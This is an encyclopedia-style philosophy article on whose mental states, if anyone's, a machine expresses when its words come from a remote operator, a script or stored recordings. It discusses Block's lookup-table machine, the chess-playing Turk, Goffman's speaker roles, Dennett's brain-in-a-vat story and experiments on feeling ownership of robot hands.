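# Attributing mental states to machines whose answers come from remote people or recordings

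## What does it mean for a machine's answers to come from somewhere else?

A machine can talk as if it believes, wants and feels things when the thinking behind its words was done by someone else, such as a person speaking through it by radio or a writer who scripted its lines a year earlier. Philosophers of mind use such machines, most of them imaginary, to test theories about what it takes to have a mind. The puzzle is who, if anyone, has the mental states that the words appear to express. Suppose a robot at a reception desk tells a visitor, "My shoulder aches, and I hope the rain stops." Taken literally, the sentence reports a pain and a hope. Whether either exists, and who has it, seems to depend on how the robot came to say the sentence.

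At least four histories could have produced the nine words the visitor hears. A person in another city may be watching the visitor through the robot's camera and choosing its words as the exchange goes on. Someone may have recorded the sentence last year, and the robot plays it back whenever a sensor by the door gets wet. A clerk in a back room, who does not understand the visitor's language, may have looked up the reply in a rulebook that lists which written shapes to send out in response to which shapes coming in. Or a program in the robot may have computed the sentence from what its cameras and sensors picked up.

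The source of an answer is the person or system whose thinking or processing settled what the answer says. The source need not be whoever built the machine, and any cleverness in its answers need not be the programmers'. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that if engineers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with it. But if the machine produces a pun that a programmer thought up and stored for exactly that point in the conversation, the credit goes to the programmer. Block also compares stored answers with a two-way radio. Someone who thinks up a reply over a radio has to hear the question, whereas whoever recorded the robot's sentence last year never heard the visitor and influenced the exchange only through the recording.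 It is harder to say who the source is in the clerk's case, because he did not decide on the answer and whoever wrote the rulebook may never have considered that particular answer.

A visitor who wonders about the robot may ask whether the sentence expresses any mind at all, whose mind it is, and how anyone standing at the desk could find out. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. When a person in another city picks the words, there is plainly a mind at work, since she understood the visitor and thought of something to say. But she may be talking about her own shoulder, playing a character who has a bad one, or reading from a script that her employer wrote. We can therefore know that she chose the words without knowing whether she has the states they describe. With the program, an engineer could trace every step that led to the sentence and still have no idea whether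 anything aches. A single sentence is very poor evidence for the visitor, and people differ in how much they read into it. Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that a judge who had never encountered modern technology might take a radio to be intelligent.

### The ache and the hope

Beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and sensations are all mental states, but the robot's sentence mentions two different kinds. The hope is a propositional attitude, a mental state whose content a "that" clause can state, as when someone hopes, believes or fears that the rain will stop. The ache is a sensation and also a conscious experience, which means that there is something it is like to have it.

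Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (2026), draws much the same line and builds a theory on it. Beliefs and desires, he argues, are things we posit to explain behaviour, and he identifies having them with having a brain whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. He makes a weaker claim about experience: given the laws of nature, it goes along with those same input-output properties, but it is not the same thing as having them. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in the textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, report a sharper division among critics of functionalism, some of whom will grant a robot beliefs and desires while insisting that it is absurd to suppose it feels anything. (A philosophical zombie, physically identical to a conscious person but without experience, is the extreme version of this thought.)

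The two halves of the robot's sentence can get different answers even without any theory. Suppose the woman in the other city has two healthy shoulders and can see, through the camera, that visitors are arriving soaked. She may sincerely hope that the rain stops. If she does, the second half of the sentence is true of her, even though the rain is hundreds of miles away, because people often have hopes about distant things. But she has no ache, and the robot's shoulder has no nerves, so the first half is false of everybody unless the robot itself can feel.

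The recording gives a different pattern. Suppose the man who made it last year really had a sore shoulder that day and wanted the rain to stop. His hope was about last year's rain, which stopped long ago. Today's visitor naturally takes the sentence to be about today's rain, but the man may be asleep or dead and need have no attitude to that rain. Unlike an ache, which is over once nobody feels it, some propositional attitudes last. A person who believes that wet floors are dangerous still believes it while asleep, so a recording of that opinion might still give the speaker's present view.

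Suppose the clerk's shoulder hurts from hours of lifting the rulebook. The sentence he sends out is, by luck, true of him. It still does not express his pain, since he has no idea that it has anything to do with shoulders and would have sent it anyway if he felt fine. Words express a state only if some connection runs from the state to the words. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make a parallel point about perception, that a person sees a thing only if the thing caused the perceptual state.

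If the answers come from a program, much depends on how it works. It might keep a record of the weather, have the goal of getting visitors in dry, and move the umbrella stand outside when the sky darkens. Many people would be willing to call some state of such a system a desire that the rain stop, though not quite a hope. Similarly, a strain gauge in the shoulder joint might trigger the words "my shoulder aches" when the joint is overloaded. The remark would be useful to a repair crew, but it would leave open whether being in that state feels like anything.

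### Why the source matters to some theories and not to others

Behaviourists hold that having a mental state consists in being disposed, or able, to behave in certain ways. Levin (2004), in the encyclopedia entry *Functionalism*, gives the admittedly crude example that to say Henry has a toothache is to say that, other things being equal, he is disposed to moan and to rub his jaw. This definition leaves out what goes on inside Henry. So for a behaviourist, the source of the robot's sentence can matter only if it affects what else the robot would do. A robot with only a single recording soon fails to behave as if it had the ache, because it cannot answer "Which shoulder?" and lifts suitcases without wincing. But if an attentive operator controls the robot over the link, it will favour one arm and keep glancing at the window. It then has the dispositions, at least while the link is up, and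 a strict behaviourist has little reason left to deny that it has the ache. The same holds for Block's imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible course of a conversation.

Levin explains why few philosophers are behaviourists now. What a belief disposes someone to do depends on what else is in his mind. Gene may believe that it is going to rain but take no umbrella, because he likes singing in the rain. A skilled actor can also become reliably disposed to behave as if in pain without being in pain. Our operator, whose own shoulders are fine, is an actor of this kind, except that she performs with a body that is not hers.

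Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other inner states. In Levin's simplified version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Silicon could play this role as well as neurons could. The source of an answer still matters a great deal, because a functionalist has to find the state that plays the role. In the remote case, the hope is in the operator. Seeing the rain caused it, and together with her beliefs about the visitor it led her to choose those words. If she is only acting, no state anywhere plays the role of the ache. The recording has a trigger and an output, with nothing in between that resembles a belief or a desire. One would have to examine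 the program's inner workings to find out whether it has such states. Pelczar describes a detailed form of functionalism, on which the brain's inner wiring counts, as the dominant one today.

Input-output functionalists hold that systems with the same relations between inputs and outputs have the same mental states, whatever lies between. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who reject the view, explain its appeal by comparing minds to amplifiers. Anything that turns signals into correspondingly bigger signals is an amplifier, however it does so. The view resembles behaviourism, but it treats mental states as causes of behaviour and requires most of those causes to be internal. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine a woman, Jane, who behaves normally because "puppeteers acting at a distance" make her do so. A behaviourist might credit her with a mind like ours, but an input-output functionalist would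 not. By the same reasoning, the robot with an operator has no ache or hope of its own, whereas a robot that behaved identically because of a complete table of replies inside it would have both.

Those last two verdicts rely heavily on the word "internal", which may not be enough to justify them. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson themselves say that, for a functionalist, it can hardly matter whether the computer running a robot is inside its body or outside and connected by two-way radio. Pelczar likewise imagines a computer controlling a human body wirelessly, and he counts the computer as that body's brain. If a computer across the street can be part of the robot, then the woman in the other city can't be ruled out just because she is far away. A more promising reason to rule her out is that she already has a mind of her own, and that her beliefs and purposes explain what the robot does. But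 that reason needs an argument beyond the bare requirement that causes be internal.

### The chess-playing Turk

The oldest well-known machine of this sort was a real one, which Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, built and first showed in 1770 at the court of Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna. It was a life-size figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It seemed to play strong chess by clockwork, but a chess player inside the cabinet chose the moves.

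Silas Weir Mitchell explained how the chess-playing machine worked in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857). The hidden player's seat ran on greased rails, so he could slide out of the way while the exhibitor opened the doors and held up a candle to show useless brass machinery. During the game, the player followed his opponent's moves from below. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and under each square hung a small iron disc that dropped and swung when a piece left the square and jumped up when one arrived. The player copied each move onto a second board, chose a reply, and used levers to make it with the figure's left arm. Before moving, he set noisy wheels going just for the sound.

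The Turk's operator sometimes used moves worked out before the performance. To take a knight around the board so that it touched every square once, the operator followed a solution marked on a pegboard. The Turk's later owner, Johann Nepomuk Mälzel, agreed to whole games only when he was sure of winning. As Evans (1939) recounts in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*, Mälzel usually offered the challenger one of seventeen endgames from a little book, all arranged so that the side to move first would win. The Turk always moved first, and the hidden player had a copy of the book, so most of the thinking in those games had been done beforehand.

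Nobody now doubts that the Turk's chess was the hidden player's. In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. His brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess. A system's performance misleads us about its own intelligence to the extent that it echoes the intelligence of another. The Turk's cabinet and levers passed on the hidden player's moves in the same way. But the Turk could also converse, using a board with letters on it, and spectators asked it about its age and whether it was married. Those questions are closer to the case of the receptionist's shoulder. The operator could have given his own age, Kempelen's idea of a good answer, or the few years since the figure was built, and spectators could not have told from the letters which of these he meant.

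The Turk's secret took decades to come out. Joseph von Racknitz published a largely correct guess about the magnets in 1789, after building a model. In 1821 Robert Willis noticed that the number of moves the figure made was unrelated to how far the exhibitor had wound the clockwork, which is good evidence that the clockwork did not control the play. In 1827 two boys on a roof in Baltimore saw the operator, William Schlumberger, climb out of the cabinet on a very hot day. The *Baltimore Gazette* printed the story on its front page, but hardly anyone believed it, and a Washington paper suggested that Mälzel had planted it as publicity. A French magazine revealed the secret again in 1834, using information that Evans traces to a former operator called Mouret. Mitchell, whose father had been among the last owners, published the first full account in 1857, three years after the Turk burned in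 Philadelphia.

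## When a person operates a machine from a distance, whose mental states does it express?

The usual answer is that the machine expresses the operator's mental states. The player hidden in the Turk noticed the threat to his queen and wanted to win, and nothing important would change if he played from another city by radio instead of with levers. This answer rests on causal reasoning, and the harder cases depend on the details of that reasoning.

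Suppose a visitor asks the robot at the reception desk whether the café is still open. The remote operator hears the question through the robot's microphone. She understands it, remembers seeing a waiter lock the café door ten minutes ago, and wants to save the visitor a walk, so she says, "It's just closed." The robot's loudspeaker repeats her words. All the understanding, remembering and wanting happens in her. A different model of robot would have relayed the same answer, but if she had missed the waiter, she would have said the café was open.

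The robot expresses the operator's mental states because a change in what she thinks makes a matching change in what it says, whereas a fault in its loudspeaker can only make the answer crackle or stop. The robot is a conduit for her intelligence, as Block says of the two-way radio. The fact that cutting her link would silence the robot isn't enough to show this, since unplugging the loudspeaker would silence it too, and a loudspeaker has no opinions.

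Even if the operator counts as the robot's brain, as a computer across the street could, the robot does not have a mind separate from hers. Its belief that the café has closed would just be her belief. Suppose she works at three reception desks in one afternoon, switching between robots. If each robot had its own mind, we would have to say that three minds share all their memories and take turns to speak. It is simpler to say that one woman is using three machines. This argument rests only on simplicity, and it would lose its force if the robot had states of its own that could conflict with hers, as it might if it ran sophisticated enough software.

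The operator can also lie. If she dislikes the visitor and tells him that the café is closed, nobody has the belief that her words appear to express. She is still the source of the answer, which she gives because she believes the café is open and wants to annoy him. If she doesn't know whether the café is open, she may ask a colleague and pass on his answer. If she believes him, the robot's answer expresses her belief, just as most of what people say expresses beliefs they got from others. If she repeats his answer in a language she doesn't understand, the robot's answer expresses only his belief.

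### Scripts and characters

Many people who speak through machines do not choose their own words. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, argued that the everyday notion of a speaker combines three roles. The animator is the body the sound comes from. The author chose the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation we assume that one person fills all three roles, but someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a press secretary who delivers a statement that a speech writer wrote and a head of state is responsible for.

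A remotely operated robot fits Goffman's scheme easily, since he already allowed that an animator may share the physical work with a loudspeaker or a telephone. Suppose an operator has to greet every guest with "We are delighted to welcome you back." She and the robot animate the sentence, a copywriter is its author, and the company is its principal, but possibly nobody is delighted. Goffman's description of the principal covers both believing the words and being committed to them, and a principal can do one without the other. He says that a principal is less a body or a mind than a person acting in some social capacity, often one who speaks as "we". If the robot announces that breakfast is included in the price, the company has to provide breakfast even if everyone who works there has forgotten about the offer. We may therefore identify the principal, and so know whom to hold to the words,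 without finding anyone who believes them.

Suppose an operator's script has her say that the fire exit is behind the lifts, and she knows that it is. Whether the announcement expresses her belief depends on what she would have done if she had believed the exit was elsewhere. If she would have read the script anyway, her belief plays no part in the announcement. If she would have refused, her belief plays some part, though a smaller one than it would in a sentence of her own.

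Playing a character is different because the operator may make up every word. The company might want the robot to be "Otto", a grumpy old machine with a bad shoulder, and leave the details to her. When she has Otto complain about his shoulder, she is the author, but she makes no claim about her own shoulder. In Goffman's terms, the "I" in a sentence refers to a figure, someone in the scene the sentence describes, who may have little to do with the speaker. A man telling a story about his youth may say "I" of somebody he feels he no longer is. Goffman treats stage acting as another case of this.

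The ache in Otto's shoulder exists only in the story, like Hamlet's grief. The operator does have beliefs about what a character like Otto would say, and she intends to amuse the guests. She may also give Otto a state of her own, for example by having him hope that the rain stops when she hopes so too. A guest can't easily tell which remarks express the operator's own states. Goffman observes that when someone simply says "The rain has started", listeners commonly assume the speaker currently believes it. A guest who assumes this when Otto says it will probably be right, because an operator has little reason to make up the weather, but he will be wrong if he takes Otto's remarks about his shoulder the same way.

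### When software does part of the work

Operators of real machines seldom control everything. In *Telepresence*, Minsky (1980) predicted that as robotics improved, operators would hand over many of their tasks to the robots and become "supervisors". Sidnell reports in *Reframing Footing* that the anthropologist Paul Kockelman has suggested extending Goffman's ideas about speaking to every form of human action. We can use this idea to ask who decided each part of what a robot does, including the parts that are not words.

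Suppose a man comes in from the rain, dragging a heavy suitcase toward the lift. The operator clicks on him to send the robot over and types "lift broken, sorry, porter?" The software walks the robot across the wet floor, corrects a slip, turns the robot's face to the man, and has it say, "I'm so sorry, sir, our lift is out of order this afternoon. Shall I call a porter?"

The message expresses the operator's belief that the lift is out of order and her intention to get the man some help. If she had thought the lift was working, she would not have typed the message. But the software added the words "this afternoon", and she knows that the lift broke down on Monday. If the software took the phrase from a maintenance record, the record is wrong, and a functionalist would want to know more about the program before saying that it believes the lift broke down this afternoon. If the software added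 the phrase because apologies often contain one like it, nobody has that belief.

The operator meant to apologise, so the apology in "I'm so sorry" is hers. Its warmth is no evidence that she felt any, because she did not choose it and the software would have produced the same phrase if she had typed her message angrily. The robot's gaze is even less informative about her, since it was directed at the man's face while she was looking at her keyboard. No belief or wish of hers played a part in correcting the robot's slip, but the same is true of most slips that people correct when they are walking.

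An operator need not choose every word for the sentences to be hers. When she talks to someone in person, she does not plan her grammar, and words often come before she has decided on them, yet nobody doubts that the sentences are hers. One reason is that she hears what she says and can take it back. She has similar control over the software's wording if she reads it as it comes out and can correct it, for example by adding "Actually, since Monday". If she has already moved on to another robot, she cannot correct the wording, and she is more like an employer who has sent someone with a message.

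The causal case also needs a restriction. A machine's movement or sentence expresses what its operator thinks only if it depends on her thinking, rather than just on something else about her, such as her breathing. In *Breathe with Me* (Wald, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), 26 people operated a small robot arm with a game controller while the arm also "breathed". A sensor over the collarbone tracked each person's breath, and two joints of the arm rose and sank by a few degrees in time with it. In the comparison condition, the breathing movement followed recordings of other people breathing at rest. When a participant steered the gripper to a cube, the movement expressed an intention. The live breathing movement depended on her just as closely, from moment to moment, but it expressed no intention or belief unless she held her breath on purpose.

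### Being there

Minsky popularised the word "telepresence", which his friend Patrick Gunkel had suggested. He imagined a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Mechanical hands somewhere else would copy every motion of the wearer's arms and fingers, and the jacket would let the wearer feel what the hands touched. He preferred the new word to "teleoperator" because it emphasised feedback to the operator. He complained that the remote-control arms then used in nuclear plants were little better than pliers. He thought good telepresence hands would feel so much like our own that we would notice no significant difference, and he called the sense of "being there" the biggest challenge.

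Minsky's best example did not involve hands. Steve Moulton, an engineer at Philco, put a television camera on top of a building and wore a helmet that made the camera turn with his head. A screen on the helmet showed him the view. Minsky reports that wearing the helmet felt like standing on the roof and looking around Philadelphia, and that leaning over was creepy. Moulton then set the camera to turn twice as far as the head, which made the wearer feel as if he had a rubber neck.

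Johanson (2015), in *The Turing Test for Telepresence*, notes that people now mostly use the word "telepresence" for video conferences good enough to make the participants feel that they are together in one place. Minsky used it for a person's feeling of being at a distant place and acting on it, whether or not anyone else is there. Our operator has telepresence in Minsky's sense if the lobby seems to surround her. Moulton, though, could feel that he was on the roof while knowing that he was not.

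### Dennett's brain in Houston

In *Where Am I?*, Dennett (1978) tells a fictional story about himself that makes it much harder to say where an operator is. The Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat in Houston, and replace every nerve connection between it and his body with radio transceivers. They tell him to think of this as merely stretching the nerves. When he wakes up, he walks to the laboratory and looks at his brain through the glass, but he can't bring himself to think that he is in the vat, being stared at by his own eyes.

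Dennett calls his brain in the vat Yorick and his body Hamlet. He first considers that he might be wherever Hamlet is. Philosophers' brain-transplant stories count against this, since if Tom and Dick swap brains, the man in Dick's old body will remember Tom's life and say that he is Tom. Dennett then considers that he might be wherever Yorick is, but he seems to be standing outside the vat and planning lunch. He also imagines robbing a bank in California and going to prison for it. If the state locked up only Yorick, by moving the vat to another institution, Hamlet could take a boat to Rio, and Dennett would consider himself a free man.

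Dennett next tries the idea that a person is wherever their point of view is, which implies that people are wherever they think they are. This seems to mean that no one can be wrong about their location, yet people do get lost. Dennett answers that someone lost in a wood still knows that they are right here, in their own body. He finds it harder to account for workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical hands. They feel the weight and slipperiness of the containers in their metal fingers, and with some effort they can switch their point of view between the isolation chamber and where they are standing. He admits that it would be extravagant to say they travel back and forth when they do this.

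On the flight to Tulsa he decides that he is in two places at once, like a man with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. The more obviously true this seems, the less it seems to matter, and he feels that some question remains. Then the radio links fail one after another, and he goes deaf, loses his voice, and goes blind. When the last link breaks, he goes from being buried alive in Oklahoma to being disembodied in Houston, apparently at the speed of light.

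The operator of a reception robot differs from Dennett because her brain and body are in the same chair. Two of his answers therefore agree about where she is, and only her point of view can put her in the lobby. She most resembles the workers in his story who operate mechanical hands, and they do not go anywhere. She is probably not in two places either, because the robot is not part of her in the way that Dennett's body under Tulsa is part of him. When he loses that body, he loses everything he could see and move. If the operator's link fails, she can take off her headphones and still see and move as usual. The answer might be less clear for a paralysed person who has lived through the same robot for years.

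Through all of this, Dennett never doubts that the thoughts Hamlet's mouth expresses are his own, wherever he is. The end of the story makes even that harder to maintain, because the technicians have built a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert, and fed it the same signals that reach Yorick. Early in the story, Dennett collapsed when he switched off the transmitter on the vat. When he switches it off again, now with a new body, nothing happens, because Hubert is in control. A master switch passes control between Yorick and Hubert, and he can flip it mid-sentence without interrupting his speech. As long as the two agree, there is a definite answer to which of them a sentence comes from, but no listener could discover it.

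Then the two brains drift apart. For two weeks, the unconnected one hears its own voice say things it does not mean. When Dennett next flips the switch, during a lecture, that brain can finally speak, and it shouts with relief. It had plenty of beliefs and wishes during those two weeks, but by the causal argument for crediting the operator, the voice clearly expressed none of them, because none of them affected what it said.

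### What the operator means by "here"

Dennett found that he could use "there" to refer to the lawn, Mars or a freckle on his arm, but he never managed to think "here in the vat". He thought that either habit was giving him systematically false thoughts or a person need not be where his brain is. The reception desk example suggests another possibility for many uses of "here". When the operator says through the robot, "It's raining here", she means the weather outside the lobby, the visitor understands her to mean that, and she is right if it is raining there. On the telephone, the same words would be about the weather at her end. So "here" can refer to the place a conversation is about even when the speaker is somewhere else. If it is raining in both cities and she says she hopes the rain stops, her hope is presumably about the rain she has been watching through the robot's camera on the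 visitor's behalf.

This can go wrong if she shivers in her own office and mutters "It's freezing in here" with the microphone open. The visitor will take it as a remark about the lobby, though her belief is about her office. "I'm here until six" is harder to interpret because it also says where the speaker is. If "here" means the lobby, the sentence is strictly false of the woman. Most people would hear it as a promise that someone will be answering at the desk until six, which she can make from anywhere. But the strict reading matters again once someone asks where she is. Johanson, who wants video meetings to be indistinguishable from meetings in person, points out that a participant could reveal that a meeting is remote just by asking that question and mentioning that he is in Gothenburg.

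### Feeling a robot's hand as one's own

If a suitcase swings into the robot's shoulder, the operator's experience depends on what the link carries. If it carries only video and sound, she sees the blow and may flinch. Minsky's jacket would also let her feel something, but he wanted it to turn heat and pain into "informative but tolerable sensation", so she might feel a crushed metal finger as a firm squeeze. In Dennett's story, the extreme case, a sprained wrist causes him real pain. He takes aspirin by mouth, and if the pain persists, he asks Houston to give codeine to the brain in the vat.

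Psychologists have studied a related feeling called the sense of ownership, the feeling that a hand or a body is one's own. They distinguish it from the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what the hand does. In *Humanlike robot hands controlled by brain activity arouse illusion of ownership*, Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2013) tested whether people could come to feel that a robot's hands were their own by moving them with thoughts alone. Forty people, mostly students, wore a cap of electrodes and a head-mounted display that showed a pair of lifelike robot hands from the angle at which people see their own. A ball lit up in front of one of the hands, and the participant imagined grasping with that hand while keeping still. In one session, the robot's hand closed whenever the software correctly read the participant's brain signals. In the other, participants did the same task and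 expected the hands to move, but they never did. At the end of both sessions, the participants watched a syringe go into the robot's left hand.

The participants then rated two feelings from 1 (absent) to 7 (very strong). The feeling that the robot's hands were their own averaged 5.15 when the hands had followed their commands and 2.93 when the hands had stayed still. The feeling that their own hand was receiving the injection averaged 4.38 and 2.83, respectively. The experimenters also measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal. In the 34 people with usable recordings, the average response to the syringe was 1.68 when the hands had moved on command and 0.90 when they had stayed still, though responses varied greatly from person to person.

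The differences between the sessions are large, but the design makes them hard to interpret. The hands either moved as the participants intended or stayed still. Without a session in which they moved against the participants' intentions, we can't tell how much of the effect came from control and how much from watching hands that seemed alive. The ratings are also weakened by a problem that *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) points out, which is that such questionnaires are sensitive to expectation and suggestion. The skin measurements help a little with this, but seeing a needle go into a hand might well alarm anybody who has spent several minutes concentrating on it.

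Delay can weaken the feeling of ownership more than the feeling of control. The review *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* describes an experiment in which people moved a virtual hand by moving their own. When the virtual hand lagged by more than 290 milliseconds, the sense of owning it almost vanished, while the sense of controlling it weakened but persisted. Yet Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2016) report in *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* that the feeling of ownership survived a noticeable delay when people moved the robot with brain signals. Perhaps this is because someone who only imagines a grasp does not feel her own hand close, so she has no sensation of movement to compare with the delayed image.

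*MESSPa* (Vimolmongkolporn, Gourmelen and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference in one of the two feelings but not the other. It tested a robot arm that its user can wear on the shoulder or leave somewhere else. A shoulder pad made the detached arm copy the wearer's upper-body movements, and four small balloons in the pad pressed on the shoulder to show where the arm was. The 13 people who used the pad reported a stronger sense of agency over the detached arm than 12 people who had steered it with a keyboard in an earlier study (p = 0.017). Their sense of ownership did not differ significantly (p = 0.734), although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. With no second task to distract them, the people with the pad were also quicker but less accurate at pointing the arm's laser at a target. An operator's feeling of control is therefore a poor measure of how closely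 the machine does what she intends.

An operator's sense of owning the arm can increase without any change in who decides what it does. In the study by Wald and colleagues, participants steered with the controller in both conditions, but they felt more strongly that the arm was part of their body when its breathing matched their own than when it matched strangers' breathing. These feelings are the operators' mental states about the machine, and they do not show that the machine feels anything.

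Nor do they show that the operator has a sensation in the machine. The participants who watched the syringe said how far it felt as if their own hand was receiving the injection, but neither of the two questions they answered was about pain. The balloons in the shoulder pad did produce a real sensation, but the wearer felt it on her own shoulder and learned from it where a distant arm was. A sensation can seem to be in a place where nothing feels anything. It might seem to be in the metal fingers, as Dennett says of the workers with mechanical hands. After losing contact with his body, Dennett has a sinking feeling in his bowels, which are by then hundreds of miles away and can no longer send him signals. He recognises it as a phantom, like those people have after an amputation. If our operator cries "Ow, my shoulder!" when the suitcase hits the robot, and a pad pressed hard enough to hurt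 her, the pain is hers. Without a pad, she was probably just startled by what she saw.

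## When a machine replays recorded answers, whose mental states does it express?

The causal argument for crediting an operator who speaks through a robot does not carry over directly to people who record a machine's answers in advance. The operator knows something about the visitor in front of the robot, but the people who made the recordings may never learn that the visitor exists. Their thinking determined the answers, but it ended before anyone asked the question. Philosophers have argued most about the extreme case, an imaginary machine with a stored reply for everything. Block described it in 1981, and Frank Jackson later nicknamed it "Blockhead".

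### An answer for everything

Block's lookup-table machine takes part in a typed conversation that lasts an hour. Typing speed and the number of keys on a keyboard are limited, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who go through them all and discard those in which the machine's side does not make sense. This takes judgement, since nonsense can be a sensible reply when the other person has asked for it. Block calls the remaining conversations sensible strings. The programmers' work ends once they have stored these strings on tape.

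Suppose a judge types "Do you like the seaside?" The machine searches the tape for every string that begins with exactly that sentence, picks one at random, and types out its second sentence, "Only out of season." The judge types "Why?" The machine searches for strings that begin with the question about the seaside, followed by "Only out of season", followed by "Why?", picks one at random, and types out its fourth sentence, "Because the beach is too crowded in August." The reply fits because a programmer approved the whole exchange when she put the string on the tape. The machine seems to remember what it said earlier only because each search matches the whole conversation so far. If the judge had typed "Why?" after a remark about giving up eggs, the search would have led to a different reply.

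Block also describes a version that stores less and doesn't rely on chance. The programmers write one reply to each remark the judge could begin with. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write one reply to each of those remarks, and continue until the replies cover the full hour of conversation. The result is a tree, and a conversation is a path down it. If the judge had only ten remarks to choose from each time, a tree for two turns would contain ten first replies and a hundred second ones. The conversation about the seaside would use two of these 110 replies, and the other 108 would answer remarks the judge never typed.

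Block thinks the programmers will find it easier to write convincing replies if they pretend to be a particular person. He suggests his Aunt Bertha (Aunt Bubbles in his later account), whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer "silly" questions. If the judge asks the machine to explain general relativity, it replies, answering as Bertha, that he should ask her nephew, the professor. If he types a long row of alternating x's and y's, it replies that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

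### What the machine was meant to refute

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which slow people have as well as quick ones. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and must say which is which. A behaviourist impressed by this test might define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, and Block wanted a counterexample to that definition.

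Block worded this definition to make it as hard to refute as possible. It refers to a capacity to answer sensibly, which a paralysed person, or a clever one playing dumb, still has even if they have no tendency to do so. The definition also avoids the problem that actors pose for behaviourist accounts of pain. Someone who feels fine can pretend perfectly to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, since they would have to work out what an intelligent person would say next.

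The lookup-table machine has the capacity to give sensible replies without working anything out. Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster (in the later account, a jukebox), and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. He concludes that this capacity is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. If he is right, input-output functionalists face a problem too, because they have to attribute the same mental states to a robot with a complete table inside it as to a person who behaves the same way. The table would be far too big to build, but a definition of intelligence has to fit imaginary cases as well as real ones.

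The example works for bodily movements as well as typed answers. Block imagines Martians who are like us except that their eyes work like film cameras, producing a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Such eyes would hardly lead us to deny that the Martians were intelligent. But at a given resolution, only a finite number of picture sequences can occur in an hour, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each. A receptionist robot built this way would rub its shoulder and glance at the rain at all the right moments.

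### Radios and relayed chess moves

Block compares his machine with a two-way radio because both are conduits for someone else's intelligence. A radio normally gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but it has no capacity to produce them itself, and they stop if that person walks away. The lookup-table machine does have this capacity. Its programmers never hear the judge's questions, and it would answer just as well if they had all died before the test began.

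Block says that the machine, not the programmers, responds to the judge's remarks, because the programmers never see them. He thinks this would be true even if the programmers added strings to the tape during the conversation, as long as they did so blindly. He contrasts this with an infamous old "machine", presumably the Turk, that had a person hidden inside.

The Turk's operator both thought and responded. In Block's example, the programmers did the thinking but were not responding to anybody, and the machine responds without thinking. This limits what the replies can express. When our remote operator says that the café has just closed, she has a belief about the café and wants to help the visitor she is looking at. The programmer who wrote "Only out of season" had no attitude to the judge. She thought that this would be a good reply for Aunt Bertha to give if anyone asked her about the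 seaside. The reply depends on that thought, because she would have written something else if she had thought differently. But it does not express a dislike of crowded beaches unless she gave Aunt Bertha her own tastes. If she was copying a real aunt, the aunt may have that dislike without knowing that the machine's reply is based on her.

Jones, the player who relays chess moves between two grandmasters, is closer to the radio. He has the second move against one of them and the first move against the other. When the first grandmaster opens, Jones makes the same move against the second, waits for the reply, and plays that against the first. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is bound to end up with a win and a loss or with two draws. He can't even take credit for the trick, which he read about in a comic book. (Block had heard from the philosopher Georges Rey that the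 story is true.)

Block uses Jones to answer the complaint that adding a condition about what goes on inside merely redefines "intelligent." We withdraw our praise of Jones when we learn how he did it, which suggests that our ordinary concept of intelligence always allowed for misleading performances.

A second objection is that Block's reasoning would attribute every machine's intelligence to its programmers. But Block credits programmers only with the replies they thought up and stored. A machine that learns may, for example, produce a pun that no one has thought of.

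Block adds in a note that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, and that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident and echoed nobody. He admits he can't say much about richer processing, except that it may involve applying abstract principles. But he thinks he doesn't need to, because even without a theory of life we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive.

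Block has one reason for crediting the programmers and another for denying that the machine has any intelligence, and the first can apply without the second. Someone who understands only English could memorise a large stock of Chinese replies and when to give them. The intelligence of the replies would not be his, but his own thinking would be as rich as anyone's, and he would have his own beliefs and wishes, perhaps including a wish to look clever.

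### Is the machine only reciting?

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but thinks Block gives the wrong reason. He thinks the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, internal processes may be chaotic.

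Block designed the machine so that its conversation would be faultless, but we can describe the same behaviour in more than one way. Suppose a suitor under a balcony recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him from the bushes. He is brilliant if we describe him as answering a woman in verse, but unremarkable if we describe him as repeating what he hears. The woman can discover that the wit is not his by looking in the bushes, without knowing what is going on in his brain. Perhaps the machine is likewise just reciting its programmers' lines, which is not conversation, however well the lines fit.

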